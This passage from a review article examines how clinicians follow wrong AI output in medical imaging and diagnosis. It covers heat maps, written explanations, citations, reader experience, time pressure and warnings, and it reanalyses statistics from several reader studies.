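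To make the biased pneumonia model, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. On the radiograph of one patient without pneumonia, the heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung disease, so the bones were irrelevant, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the flaw and stop relying on the predictions.

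Clinicians could have missed the flaw for several reasons. Jabbour points out that they have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Here, they had to know that the colours marked areas that influenced the prediction, not necessarily areas of disease, and realise that an AI could be using bones to estimate age. Two-thirds of the participants (66.7%) did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics. Most participants also treated patients on hospital wards, and radiologists might have understood the maps better.

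A clinician who saw that the heat map showed a bad reason for the AI's diagnosis still had to diagnose the patient unaided, because the AI's diagnosis could still be right. For example, an 80-year-old may well have pneumonia even if the AI predicted it from their bones. The study did not test which of these obstacles mattered most.

### Why heat maps rarely expose errors

Jabbour's biased models produced unusually revealing heat maps. When ordinary software is wrong, the map usually highlights a plausible area. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two neural networks on chest radiographs from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. No clinicians took part. The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the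 chest, where a score of 1 meant the highlighting was spread evenly over the image.

For one of the networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121, more than 97% of the maps for reported diseases scored above 1. Roughly half to two-thirds of its positive findings were false, but the typical score was about 1.6 whether the network was right or wrong. At the Vietnamese hospitals, keeping only the half of the findings with the most chest-centred maps would have lowered the share of false findings from 56.6% to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the network was most confident would have lowered it to 42.1%. At the hospital that supplied the training images, selecting by heat map would have slightly raised the share of false findings. However, a radiologist might notice a map that highlights the wrong part of the chest, which the score can't detect.

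Part of the problem is how software produces these maps. Many networks divide the image into $n$ regions, calculate the evidence $M_i$ for a disease in each region, and average it to get the disease's score:

$$\text{score}=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and one common kind of heat map displays the values of $M_i$. Chapagai and colleagues point out that such a map is a rearrangement of the score and gives no independent evidence about whether the score is right. A high score produces bright areas whether or not it is correct.

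A misplaced heat map can also accompany a correct result. In about 31% of the cases where DenseNet-121 correctly reported a disease at the second American hospital, the brightest point of the map fell outside the area that radiologists had outlined. A clinician who rejected every finding with a misplaced map would reject many correct ones. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a cancer that readers had called benign and the AI correctly called malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept the wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose this case as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

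Other maps are too vague to check. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of AI for a muscle disease, radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) made more false diagnoses with heat maps than with other kinds of explanation. But they saw only one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind, so the difference could be due to the cases.

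### Boxes and typical examples

Researchers distinguish between local explanations, which show why the AI made a particular prediction, and global explanations, which show how it works in general. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared the two in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious part of the chest radiograph, and the global explanation was a typical radiograph of the suggested disease, shown beside the patient's with a note that the AI had found them similar. The AI was simulated, and radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

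The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each opened eight radiographs, looked at the AI's advice and then accepted, changed or rejected it. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two.

| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
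| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was right, a box clearly helped more than a typical example, consistent with the benefit Gaube and colleagues had found for correct annotations. When the advice was wrong, the 2.5-point difference was not meaningful (p = 0.39). If all the readings were independent, the true effect of using a box could range from 11 points worse to six points better. The paper reports standard errors of about one point for these percentages, but calculating them from the counts gives about three points. Physicians did better with the box on four of the eight radiographs and better with the typical example on the other four.

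The experiment therefore doesn't show whether boxes are more dangerous than typical examples or equally safe. It also can't show whether either is better than no explanation, because every participant saw one. Without unaided diagnoses for comparison, the drop of 59 to 69 points between right and wrong advice doesn't measure harm.

Prinster and colleagues do report one sign that boxes encourage undue trust. They calculated "simple trust" from how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and it was higher with boxes even when the advice was wrong. But this measure combines agreement with speed. Physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on wrong advice with a box and 23.5 seconds with a typical example, which gave them a second radiograph to compare. They could have agreed faster with boxes because they checked less or just because they had less to look at. Paul Yi, one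 of the senior authors, nevertheless advises developers to consider how the form of an explanation affects reliance, according to RSNA.

### True details in support of a wrong diagnosis

The best evidence for the worry comes from written explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged whether a finding suggested by an AI was present on each of 80 chest radiographs. They saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct, regardless of whether the suggestion was correct.

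When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text misled participants most when its details were largely true. When the suggestion was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate, text made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. A sentence may, for instance, correctly describe the position and size of a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A reader who checks the description will see that it matches the image, which may make the diagnosis seem more credible.

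Kayser and colleagues also found that explanations helped when correct suggestions came with accurate explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. In these cases, participants were more accurate with a heat map and text together than with no explanation. But a heat map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when its quality didn't match that of the AI's suggestion. Across all the radiographs, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

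Participants did not prefer the explanations that protected them best. They rated text as the most useful, and they thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate by design. Developers who choose explanations based on clinicians' preferences could therefore choose the kind that makes errors most persuasive.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

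A language model can also cite published sources for its answer. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered 16 written questions, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

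Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 |

By subtraction, physicians gave up only six of the 473 correct answers that CORA agreed with, so ordinary changes of mind were rare. The counts in the table are small and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%), but the 57-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

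It is much less clear that the citations caused the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign physicians to see supportive or unsupportive passages, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already begun to doubt their own answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support, so the doubt could have caused both the rating and the switch. The wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in themselves. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would have kept more of their correct answers without them.

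Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, it may confirm that a drug treats a disease when the question is which drug to try first. The display may have made this harder to notice, because it highlighted sentences relevant to the question and answer options. It also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so physicians could not judge how authoritative a source was.

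Physicians still had good reason to take apparent support seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Physicians also corrected their own wrong answers more often when they thought a passage supported CORA's right one (93 of 121) than when they did not (17 of 50). Ignoring the citations could have prevented some of the 15 harmful switches, but also many of these corrections.

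The experiment also required physicians to read and rate every passage, which many would not do in a clinic. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. Those participants were not experts, and the study measured stated trust rather than decisions, but a physician who never opens the sources has no better way to tell whether they are relevant.

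### What the reader can check

An explanation can protect clinicians from wrong AI output only if they can check it against evidence that does not come from the AI, and if a failed check is a good reason to reject the output. Heat maps usually meet neither condition. Clinicians can see which area is highlighted but cannot tell from the image whether the network used it sensibly, and the output may be right even when the map looks wrong.

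A box is easier to check because the reader only has to look inside it. Even so, false "Abnormal" labels with a box led to many unnecessary CT requests in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. A box also doesn't help the reader name a real abnormality or find disease elsewhere.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found the same limit in AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. Explanations of individual lesions let radiologists find local errors, but did not let them evaluate how the AI had staged the cancer as a whole. A radiologist could confirm that every marked lesion was real and still miss a mistake in the stage.

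Written explanations and citations give physicians more to check, but they have to check the claim the answer depends on. They can confirm that a shadow is in the lower left lung without confirming that it is pneumonia, or that a source is about the right disease without confirming that it supports the treatment. Chanda and colleagues propose testing software that indicates whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. This could direct physicians to the claim that matters, but if the software was wrong, it would give them another reason to trust a wrong answer.

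## Reader experience, confidence and workload

The claim that inexperienced clinicians are more vulnerable to AI errors can mean that they are less accurate to begin with, that they more often abandon a correct answer when the AI gives a different one, or that their accuracy falls more overall. A study can find one of these without the others.

Suppose a novice and an expert read the same 100 cases, and the AI is wrong about all of them.

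| Reader | Right without AI | Right answers given up | Right with AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 16 (40%) | 24 | 16 points |
| Expert | 80 | 20 (25%) | 60 | 20 points |

The novice starts lower, switches more readily and finishes far behind, but the expert loses more accuracy because the expert had twice as many right answers to lose. If $a$ is a reader's unaided accuracy on these cases, $h$ the rate of harmful switches and $c$ the share of wrong answers that the reader corrects in spite of the wrong output, then

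$$\text{loss}=ah-(1-a)c$$

In the laryngeal study, $a$ was 38.6%, $h$ was 27.5% and $c$ was 3.1%, which gives the 8.7-point loss that Hou and colleagues reported.

Two groups with similar unaided accuracy can also lose very different amounts of it when the AI is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares an art task for non-experts with a dermatology task for professionals. On the cases with misleading advice, unaided accuracy was about 51% in both tasks, but with the advice it fell by 17.2 points in art and 7.1 in dermatology. The art participants gave up an average of 33% of their right answers and the dermatology participants 15%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The dermatology participants also adopted good advice less often. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 10% of cases, compared with 31% in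 art. Expertise may not explain these differences, because the tasks differed as well as the people.

### Experience across different tasks

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that compare readers by experience and include unaided readings of the same cases. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall, and MR angiography is a scan of the blood vessels. Three residents, three general radiologists and three neuroradiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm on ten of the scans.

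Without AI, all three groups were about equally good at dismissing the vessels that the software would falsely mark. The residents rated them "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, the general radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. With the false marks, the residents did so in seven readings and the general radiologists in 14, while the neuroradiologists stayed at 19. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times, up from nine without AI.

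A reader who moves from "certainly not" to "probably not" is less certain but has not yet made a wrong diagnosis. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.20), and each group had only three readers. Without AI, the residents found 69% of real aneurysms, while the others found at least 94%. Correct AI marks raised the residents' sensitivity to 100%, the largest gain of any group.

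The table sets this experiment beside those from earlier sections. "No baseline" means that nobody read the cases without AI.

| Study and task | Readers compared | Who started lower? | Who followed wrong output more? | Who lost more accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, brain aneurysms | Residents and neuroradiologists | Level on false marks | Residents | Probably residents |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram categories | 5 months and 11 years of mammography | No baseline | Less experienced | No baseline |
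| Povyakalo and colleagues, mammograms with CAD | 44 lower-scoring and 6 top-scoring readers | Lower-scoring | No figure | Top-scoring, on harder cancers |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest radiographs | Other physicians and radiologists | No baseline | Other physicians | No baseline |
| Bond and colleagues, ECGs | Other fellows and cardiology fellows | Other fellows (estimate) | Other fellows, possibly by chance | Unclear |
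| Tschandl and colleagues, skin lesions | Novices and experts | No figures by group | No figures by group | Every group lost |

The less experienced or less specialised readers are always the ones who followed wrong output more, where the table names such a group. The last column is much less consistent, partly because half of the studies lack the data for it and partly because better readers have more accuracy to lose. The only row in which better readers lost more also has the weakest analysis, since regression to the mean could explain the result.

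In the radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the accuracy of all participants together by 4.8. The paper lists 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, so if both groups contributed a similar number of readings per person, the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell little or not at all on average.

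In the laryngeal study, accuracy rose by 13.3 points among postgraduate trainees and 3.3 points among chief physicians. These averages combine cases with correct and incorrect AI output, so they can't show how experience affects the harm from incorrect output. The chief physicians may have gained less from correct output, lost more to incorrect output, or both. Each of these groups had only six clinicians, and Hou and colleagues found no clear difference by experience across all 32 clinicians.

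*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of studies on chest CT and chest radiographs, found the same disagreement about overall benefit, with less experienced physicians gaining more from AI in some studies and more experienced physicians gaining more in others. Less experienced readers vary more among themselves, so a small study can easily miss an effect on them.

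### Years of practice among 140 radiologists

The largest study of individual differences, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found almost no relationship between experience and the effect of AI. In it, 140 radiologists read chest radiographs from a pool of 324 patients, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Their error was the distance between their estimate and the reference probability, and the effect of AI was how much it reduced this error.

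Individual results ranged from 1.3 points worse with AI to 1.4 points better. These numbers are small because they average over many findings, most of which are absent in most patients. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether a radiograph was abnormal at all, results with AI ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit more from AI, based on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. The half with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09. A perfect prediction would have separated the halves by 0.83 points, so the benefit did vary between radiologists, but these three characteristics did not predict it.

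Readers' unaided skill did not reliably predict how AI affected them either. Yu and colleagues guarded against regression to the mean by measuring skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but spurious relationship in which AI appeared to help the weakest readers most.

These results are consistent with the finding that inexperienced readers follow wrong output more often, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong predictions together. A radiologist who adopts nearly every suggestion gains more when the AI is right and loses more when it is wrong, and may see the same net effect as a colleague who ignores most suggestions. In addition, all their participants were radiologists, whereas the aneurysm study compared specialists with residents who had spent no more than a year in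 neuroradiology. Experience may matter a great deal in the first year or two of a task and very little after that.

Years of practice are a crude measure of skill. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists each read 50 chest radiographs without AI. Junior doctors scored an average of 593, intermediate doctors 597 and senior doctors 599, only 1% more than the junior group. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may have spent most of them on other kinds of scan, and may seldom have learned which of their readings were wrong. The number of similar cases a reader has interpreted, or their score on a test of such cases, should be a better measure of their skill than years of practice.

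### The size and direction of the AI's error

The size of the AI's error did predict its effect on radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors shrank by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 16.8 points (interval 9.4 to 24.3). Such large AI errors were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in the most accurate range. The pattern also varied by disease and reversed for two of the 15 findings, consolidation and bacterial pneumonia.

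Radiologists' errors grew by about three to five points when the AI overestimated probabilities by 20 to 60 points, but shrank by two to three points when it underestimated them by the same amount. A wrong AI estimate can still be closer to the truth than the radiologist's own. If the reference probability is 70% and a radiologist would have said 20%, an AI estimate of 40% pulls the radiologist's answer in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these averages, because the AI's error, the radiologist's error and the difficulty of the case are related.

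### Confidence and trust in the tool

A clinician who disagrees with the software has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. Either low confidence in their own reading or high trust in the software can lead the clinician to switch to the software's answer. The inexperienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had both low confidence in themselves and high trust in the software.

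Many readers in the aneurysm study worried little about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed that a commercial product must have been optimised to find every one. Two also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. The software's output can therefore lead to an extra scan even when the clinician doesn't trust it. In the radiography study, where the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, participants reported less trust by the end, but wrong output still misled the students.

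To show that low confidence leads to switching, researchers have to measure confidence before the AI output appears, because agreement with the output reassures people and disagreement unsettles them. Tschandl and colleagues measured confidence indirectly, by how long readers took to give a first answer, and found that readers changed slow answers more often than quick ones. Cabitza and colleagues and Cîrlig and colleagues collected confidence ratings with the first answer. The ECG fellows rated their confidence after seeing the computer's diagnosis, so their ratings can't show whether doubt came before or after its influence.

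Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured confidence at both points. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The researchers scored reliance on the AI as

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Keeping the first estimate scores 0, and adopting the AI's scores 1.

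Average reliance was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-point scale of experience and by 0.03 for each step up a five-point scale of initial confidence. Over the whole scale, that is a fall of 0.18 for experience and 0.12 for confidence, though the effect of confidence was only just significant (p = 0.050). Confidence recorded with the AI's estimate on screen rose with reliance instead, probably because people feel surer once they have agreed with something.

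The score ignores the direction of a change, which could produce part of this pattern. A pathologist who first says 20%, ignores an AI estimate of 40% and says 10% two weeks later still scores 0.25. Inexperienced or unsure pathologists may be less consistent from one session to the next. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects ordinary inconsistency.

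*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, uses data from radiologists who gave probabilities of disease. When the AI made a confident prediction, radiologists with extreme opinions that it contradicted moved further than those with intermediate ones. This does not necessarily contradict the link between low confidence and switching, because the radiologists with extreme opinions also started further from the AI's prediction. If the AI's estimate is 90%, a radiologist who starts at 5% and moves halfway shifts by about 43 points, while one who starts at 50% and moves halfway shifts by 20, even though both give the estimate the same weight.

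The aneurysm study has a similar complication. Most of the ratings that rose after a false mark had been "certainly not" when readers worked without AI. That was also the most common rating and had the most room to rise, so the result doesn't show that confident readers are easier to mislead.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In both sessions of the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share. If a pathologist approves a sample with too few tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

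| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the harmful switches | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Harmful switches made up 7% of the assisted estimates, with or without the time limit. As in the lung pathology trial, this is a share of all estimates, so the rate must be higher among cases where a harmful switch was possible. Some of the 38 harmful switches may also be ordinary variation, since an estimate could cross the threshold by changing from 24% one week to 27% another, even without the AI.

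The AI brought pathologists' estimates closer to the truth on average but did not improve their decisions at the 25% threshold. They followed the AI across that threshold 67 times, 38 times to the wrong side and 29 times to the right side.

Time pressure may still affect how often harmful switches occur, even though there were 19 with it and 19 without it. If the estimates were independent, the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a rate of 7%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few harmful switches to detect a difference.

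They conclude that time pressure made the harmful switches more severe, because the average error in them rose by 8.4 points. They didn't test this statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, a rough interval for the change runs from a 4-point fall to a 21-point rise, so chance could explain it. The rise in reliance is better supported (p = 0.017), and relying more on a wrong estimate would move the answer further from the correct one. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise in reliance within the harmful switches, from 0.58 to 0.65, but didn't test it either.

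Research outside medicine is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. A hurried person may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or may not have time to take it in.

### Fatigue, case volume and prolonged use

A countdown on each image does not simulate a hospital workload well. Pathologists and radiologists usually have a long list of cases and can decide which ones to read quickly. They also get tired, which is unlikely to happen after 20 images.

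The evidence is even thinner for radiology. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a viewpoint article on breast imaging, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) list fatigue, rapid reading, distractions and interruptions among the causes of overlooked findings. They describe a plausible but invented case in which a radiologist in a busy screening session sees no AI marks on a mammogram, signs it off as negative and misses a small cancer. No radiology experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied fatigue or the number of cases and measured how often radiologists then followed wrong AI output.

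Reading speed alone is a poor substitute for such an experiment, because faster reading may be careless in one group and efficient in another. In the aneurysm study, AI shortened average reading time by 28% for residents and 23% for neuroradiologists, but only the residents became significantly more suspicious of falsely marked vessels.

The effect of prolonged use is also hard to infer from reader studies, which usually last a few sessions. Yu and colleagues could not analyse whether their radiologists got better at using the AI as they read more cases, because the design randomised the order of conditions. Over months of daily use, a radiologist could learn where a tool tends to fail, or could get used to agreeing with it.

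An experiment on fatigue would need unaided readings at both the start and the end of a long session, because tired readers make more mistakes even without AI. Suppose that, on cases the AI gets wrong, rested radiologists are correct 70% of the time on their own and give up 20% of those correct answers after seeing the AI's output, while tired radiologists are correct 60% of the time and give up 25%. Wrong output would lower accuracy by 14 points in the rested group, to 56%, and by 15 points in the tired group, to 45%. The losses would be almost the same, even though the tired radiologists switch more often and finish with lower accuracy.

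## Warnings, training and disclosed accuracy

Most clinicians know generally that software can be wrong. A hospital can also warn them before they use a tool, give them its error rate or train them to evaluate its output, and some will have seen the tool fail. They still don't know which outputs are wrong, so this knowledge and training help only if they lead clinicians to check the output more carefully and find the error.

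General awareness that an aid can fail is not enough to prevent automation bias. Skitka told the students in her flight simulation that the aid could fail, and they underrated its reliability, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in his AuntMinnieEurope commentary, writes that radiologists can tell when they are tired, but that automation bias is "invisible from the inside". A radiologist who knows about the bias may not notice it in a particular decision, because accepting a wrong output can feel the same as agreeing with a right one.

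### Videos about the strengths and pitfalls of AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether a clinician's attitude to AI matters. They had 92 radiologists assign a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms, using a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was real. Eight of the AI's 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

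The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. Four had the same explanations of the AI's suggestions but different introductions: a video on the effectiveness of medical AI, a video on its pitfalls, a video on both, or no video. The other three saw no video. One of these had no explanations, one could open a heat map, and one could open a heat map and a chart of how features such as a lesion's shape had supposedly influenced the AI.

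Radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected their errors. The study had no unaided round, so the 50-point gap again includes the benefit of right suggestions. Under the simple model applied earlier to the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, unaided accuracy would be 56% and wrong suggestions would lower it by 28 points, close to the losses estimated there.

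The evidence that the pitfalls video failed is weaker than it looks, because the researchers may have compared the video groups on an average in which grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. They must have used such an average to compare radiologists with more and less experience of AI. They reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories for those groups, but 36% of all grades were wrong by at least one category, so an average that ignored direction would have been at least 0.36. The AI's errors were also balanced between too high and too low, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have had an average error of zero, the same as one who graded every breast correctly. If the researchers used this measure for the video groups, they could have missed a warning that worked.

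The groups were also small, with about 13 radiologists in each, and each radiologist saw eight wrong suggestions. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 percentage points between groups in accuracy on these suggestions, even if all the decisions were independent.

Radiologists' attitudes may affect how they use correct suggestions. Of the decisions in which someone looked at a correct suggestion and chose a lower category, only 4% came from radiologists who had seen the positive video, although they were probably about a seventh of the participants. The researchers looked at many such patterns, so this one could easily be a coincidence.

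The student poster, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology*, also concludes that priming and explanations did not reduce automation bias. Its result on priming probably comes from this experiment, so it adds little independent evidence.

### An instruction to ignore the marks

Kunar and Watson tested more direct warnings in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. Each of the three experiments had 40 people from the University of Warwick's participant pool, mostly young adults. None were clinicians or had training in reading mammograms. They learned to recognise a few masses that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms, then searched hundreds of images, some of which had a red CAD box.

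In the first experiment, half the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and half read that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. In the other two experiments, the researchers told half the participants to use the boxes and told the other half that the boxes were often incorrect, adding "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The table shows how the warned group compared with the encouraged group.

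| Experiment | Images with a mass | Missed masses, box in the wrong place | Missed masses, no box | False alarms on healthy images with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild warning | 50% | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 2, strong warning | 50% | Fewer (p = 0.04) | No clear difference | Fewer (p = 0.03) |
| 3, strong warning | 10% | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fewer (p = 0.005) |

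The strong warning reduced false alarms in both experiments that used it, but it reduced missed cancers only when half the images contained cancer, a far higher proportion than in breast screening. It made no measurable difference for cancers without a box, although unmarked mammograms badly misled radiologists in the experiments by Alberdi and Taib. People can follow an instruction to ignore a box by looking elsewhere, but not when the image has no box.

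The experiments compared a warning with encouragement and had no group without a message. If encouragement made people rely on the boxes more than they otherwise would, part of the difference between the groups is harm from the encouragement. Kunar and Watson also rate the evidence for both effects in the second experiment as only "anecdotal".

In all three experiments, participants who were told to ignore the boxes still made more false alarms when a healthy image had a box than when it had none. Kunar and Watson suggest that a conspicuous mark captures attention automatically, so people look at it even after deciding not to use it. A clinic could hardly give this instruction anyway, because it would have no reason to install software that its clinicians had to ignore.

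### Experience of the tool failing

The third experiment also shows that people may learn little from a tool's failures. Each participant saw 305 boxes in 1,000 images, and 245 of the boxes were wrong. But participants received no feedback, so they could recognise a box as wrong only if they had already judged the image correctly.

Some readers in the British CAD experiment did not notice that the software was missing far more cancers than before. In the radiography study, wrong output misled students even though participants came to trust the tool less. Experience with a tool can also build trust, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions.

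Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a line each time they overrule the software or defer to it after disagreeing, so that after a year they know where it fails in their department. This record could supply the missing feedback if someone later adds the true diagnoses. But radiologists who see the output first and never form a separate opinion have no disagreement to record, and the software may mislead them most in those cases.

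### What an average accuracy tells a reader

A hospital could instead tell clinicians how often the tool is wrong. A true error rate is useful for deciding how much weight to give the tool, but it is the same for every case. If the software reports "normal", a clinician who knows its sensitivity and specificity can update the odds of cancer:

$$\text{odds after "normal"}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

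With the 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity used earlier for chest radiographs, the multiplier is 0.13 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.15. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of cancer at 30% should lower it to about 6%. One who sees an obvious mass and puts it at 95% should lower it only to about 74%.

The multiplier is the same whether the "normal" is right or wrong, so if the faint shadow is a cancer, a radiologist who uses the error rate correctly becomes less suspicious of it. Only the radiologist's own examination of the image can distinguish this case from the many in which "normal" is right. The calculation also assumes that the software and the radiologist make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same faint cancers, a "normal" result is weaker evidence than the multiplier implies, and the radiologist should lower the 30% by less.

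An accurate rate can also mislead clinicians if it comes from a different population. In Kunar and Watson's second and third experiments, CAD put a box on 60% of the cancers and on 25% of the healthy images. Half the images in the second experiment contained cancer, and 57% of the boxes were in the right place. That fell to 20% in the third, where only a tenth of the images contained cancer. A person who knew only the 60% figure would have trusted the boxes far too much in the third experiment.

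Few experiments have tested what clinicians do with this kind of information. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulation with CT scans of lung nodules, compared onboarding tutorials for an AI tool. The type of tutorial did not significantly affect the radiologists' assessments. However, the radiologists changed their nodule findings in only 27 of 140 assessments, their estimates of the probability of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12, so there were few changes for a tutorial to influence. These figures also combine right and wrong AI output, so they can't show whether a tutorial helped when the output was wrong.

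Bernstein and colleagues told participants in every session with AI that the AI's area under the curve was above 0.85, so the effect of that claim is unknown. It may have made the AI's errors more persuasive.

Information about the individual case seems to influence readers more. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that readers' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the AI's certainty about that case. The study probably had only four readers, judging by its published correlations with personality traits. Showing the AI's certainty protects readers only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and the experiments with skin lesions suggest that confident errors are especially persuasive.

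Clinicians may also disregard a high accuracy rate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It adds that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will rely on a tool in proportion to its stated accuracy.

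### Twenty hours of training

Formal training is a common recommendation. Conti and colleagues list it as one remedy for bias in breast imaging, and the student poster recommends programmes that build independent diagnostic skill before clinicians start using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of physicians who had already received such training. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and their colleagues ran it in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

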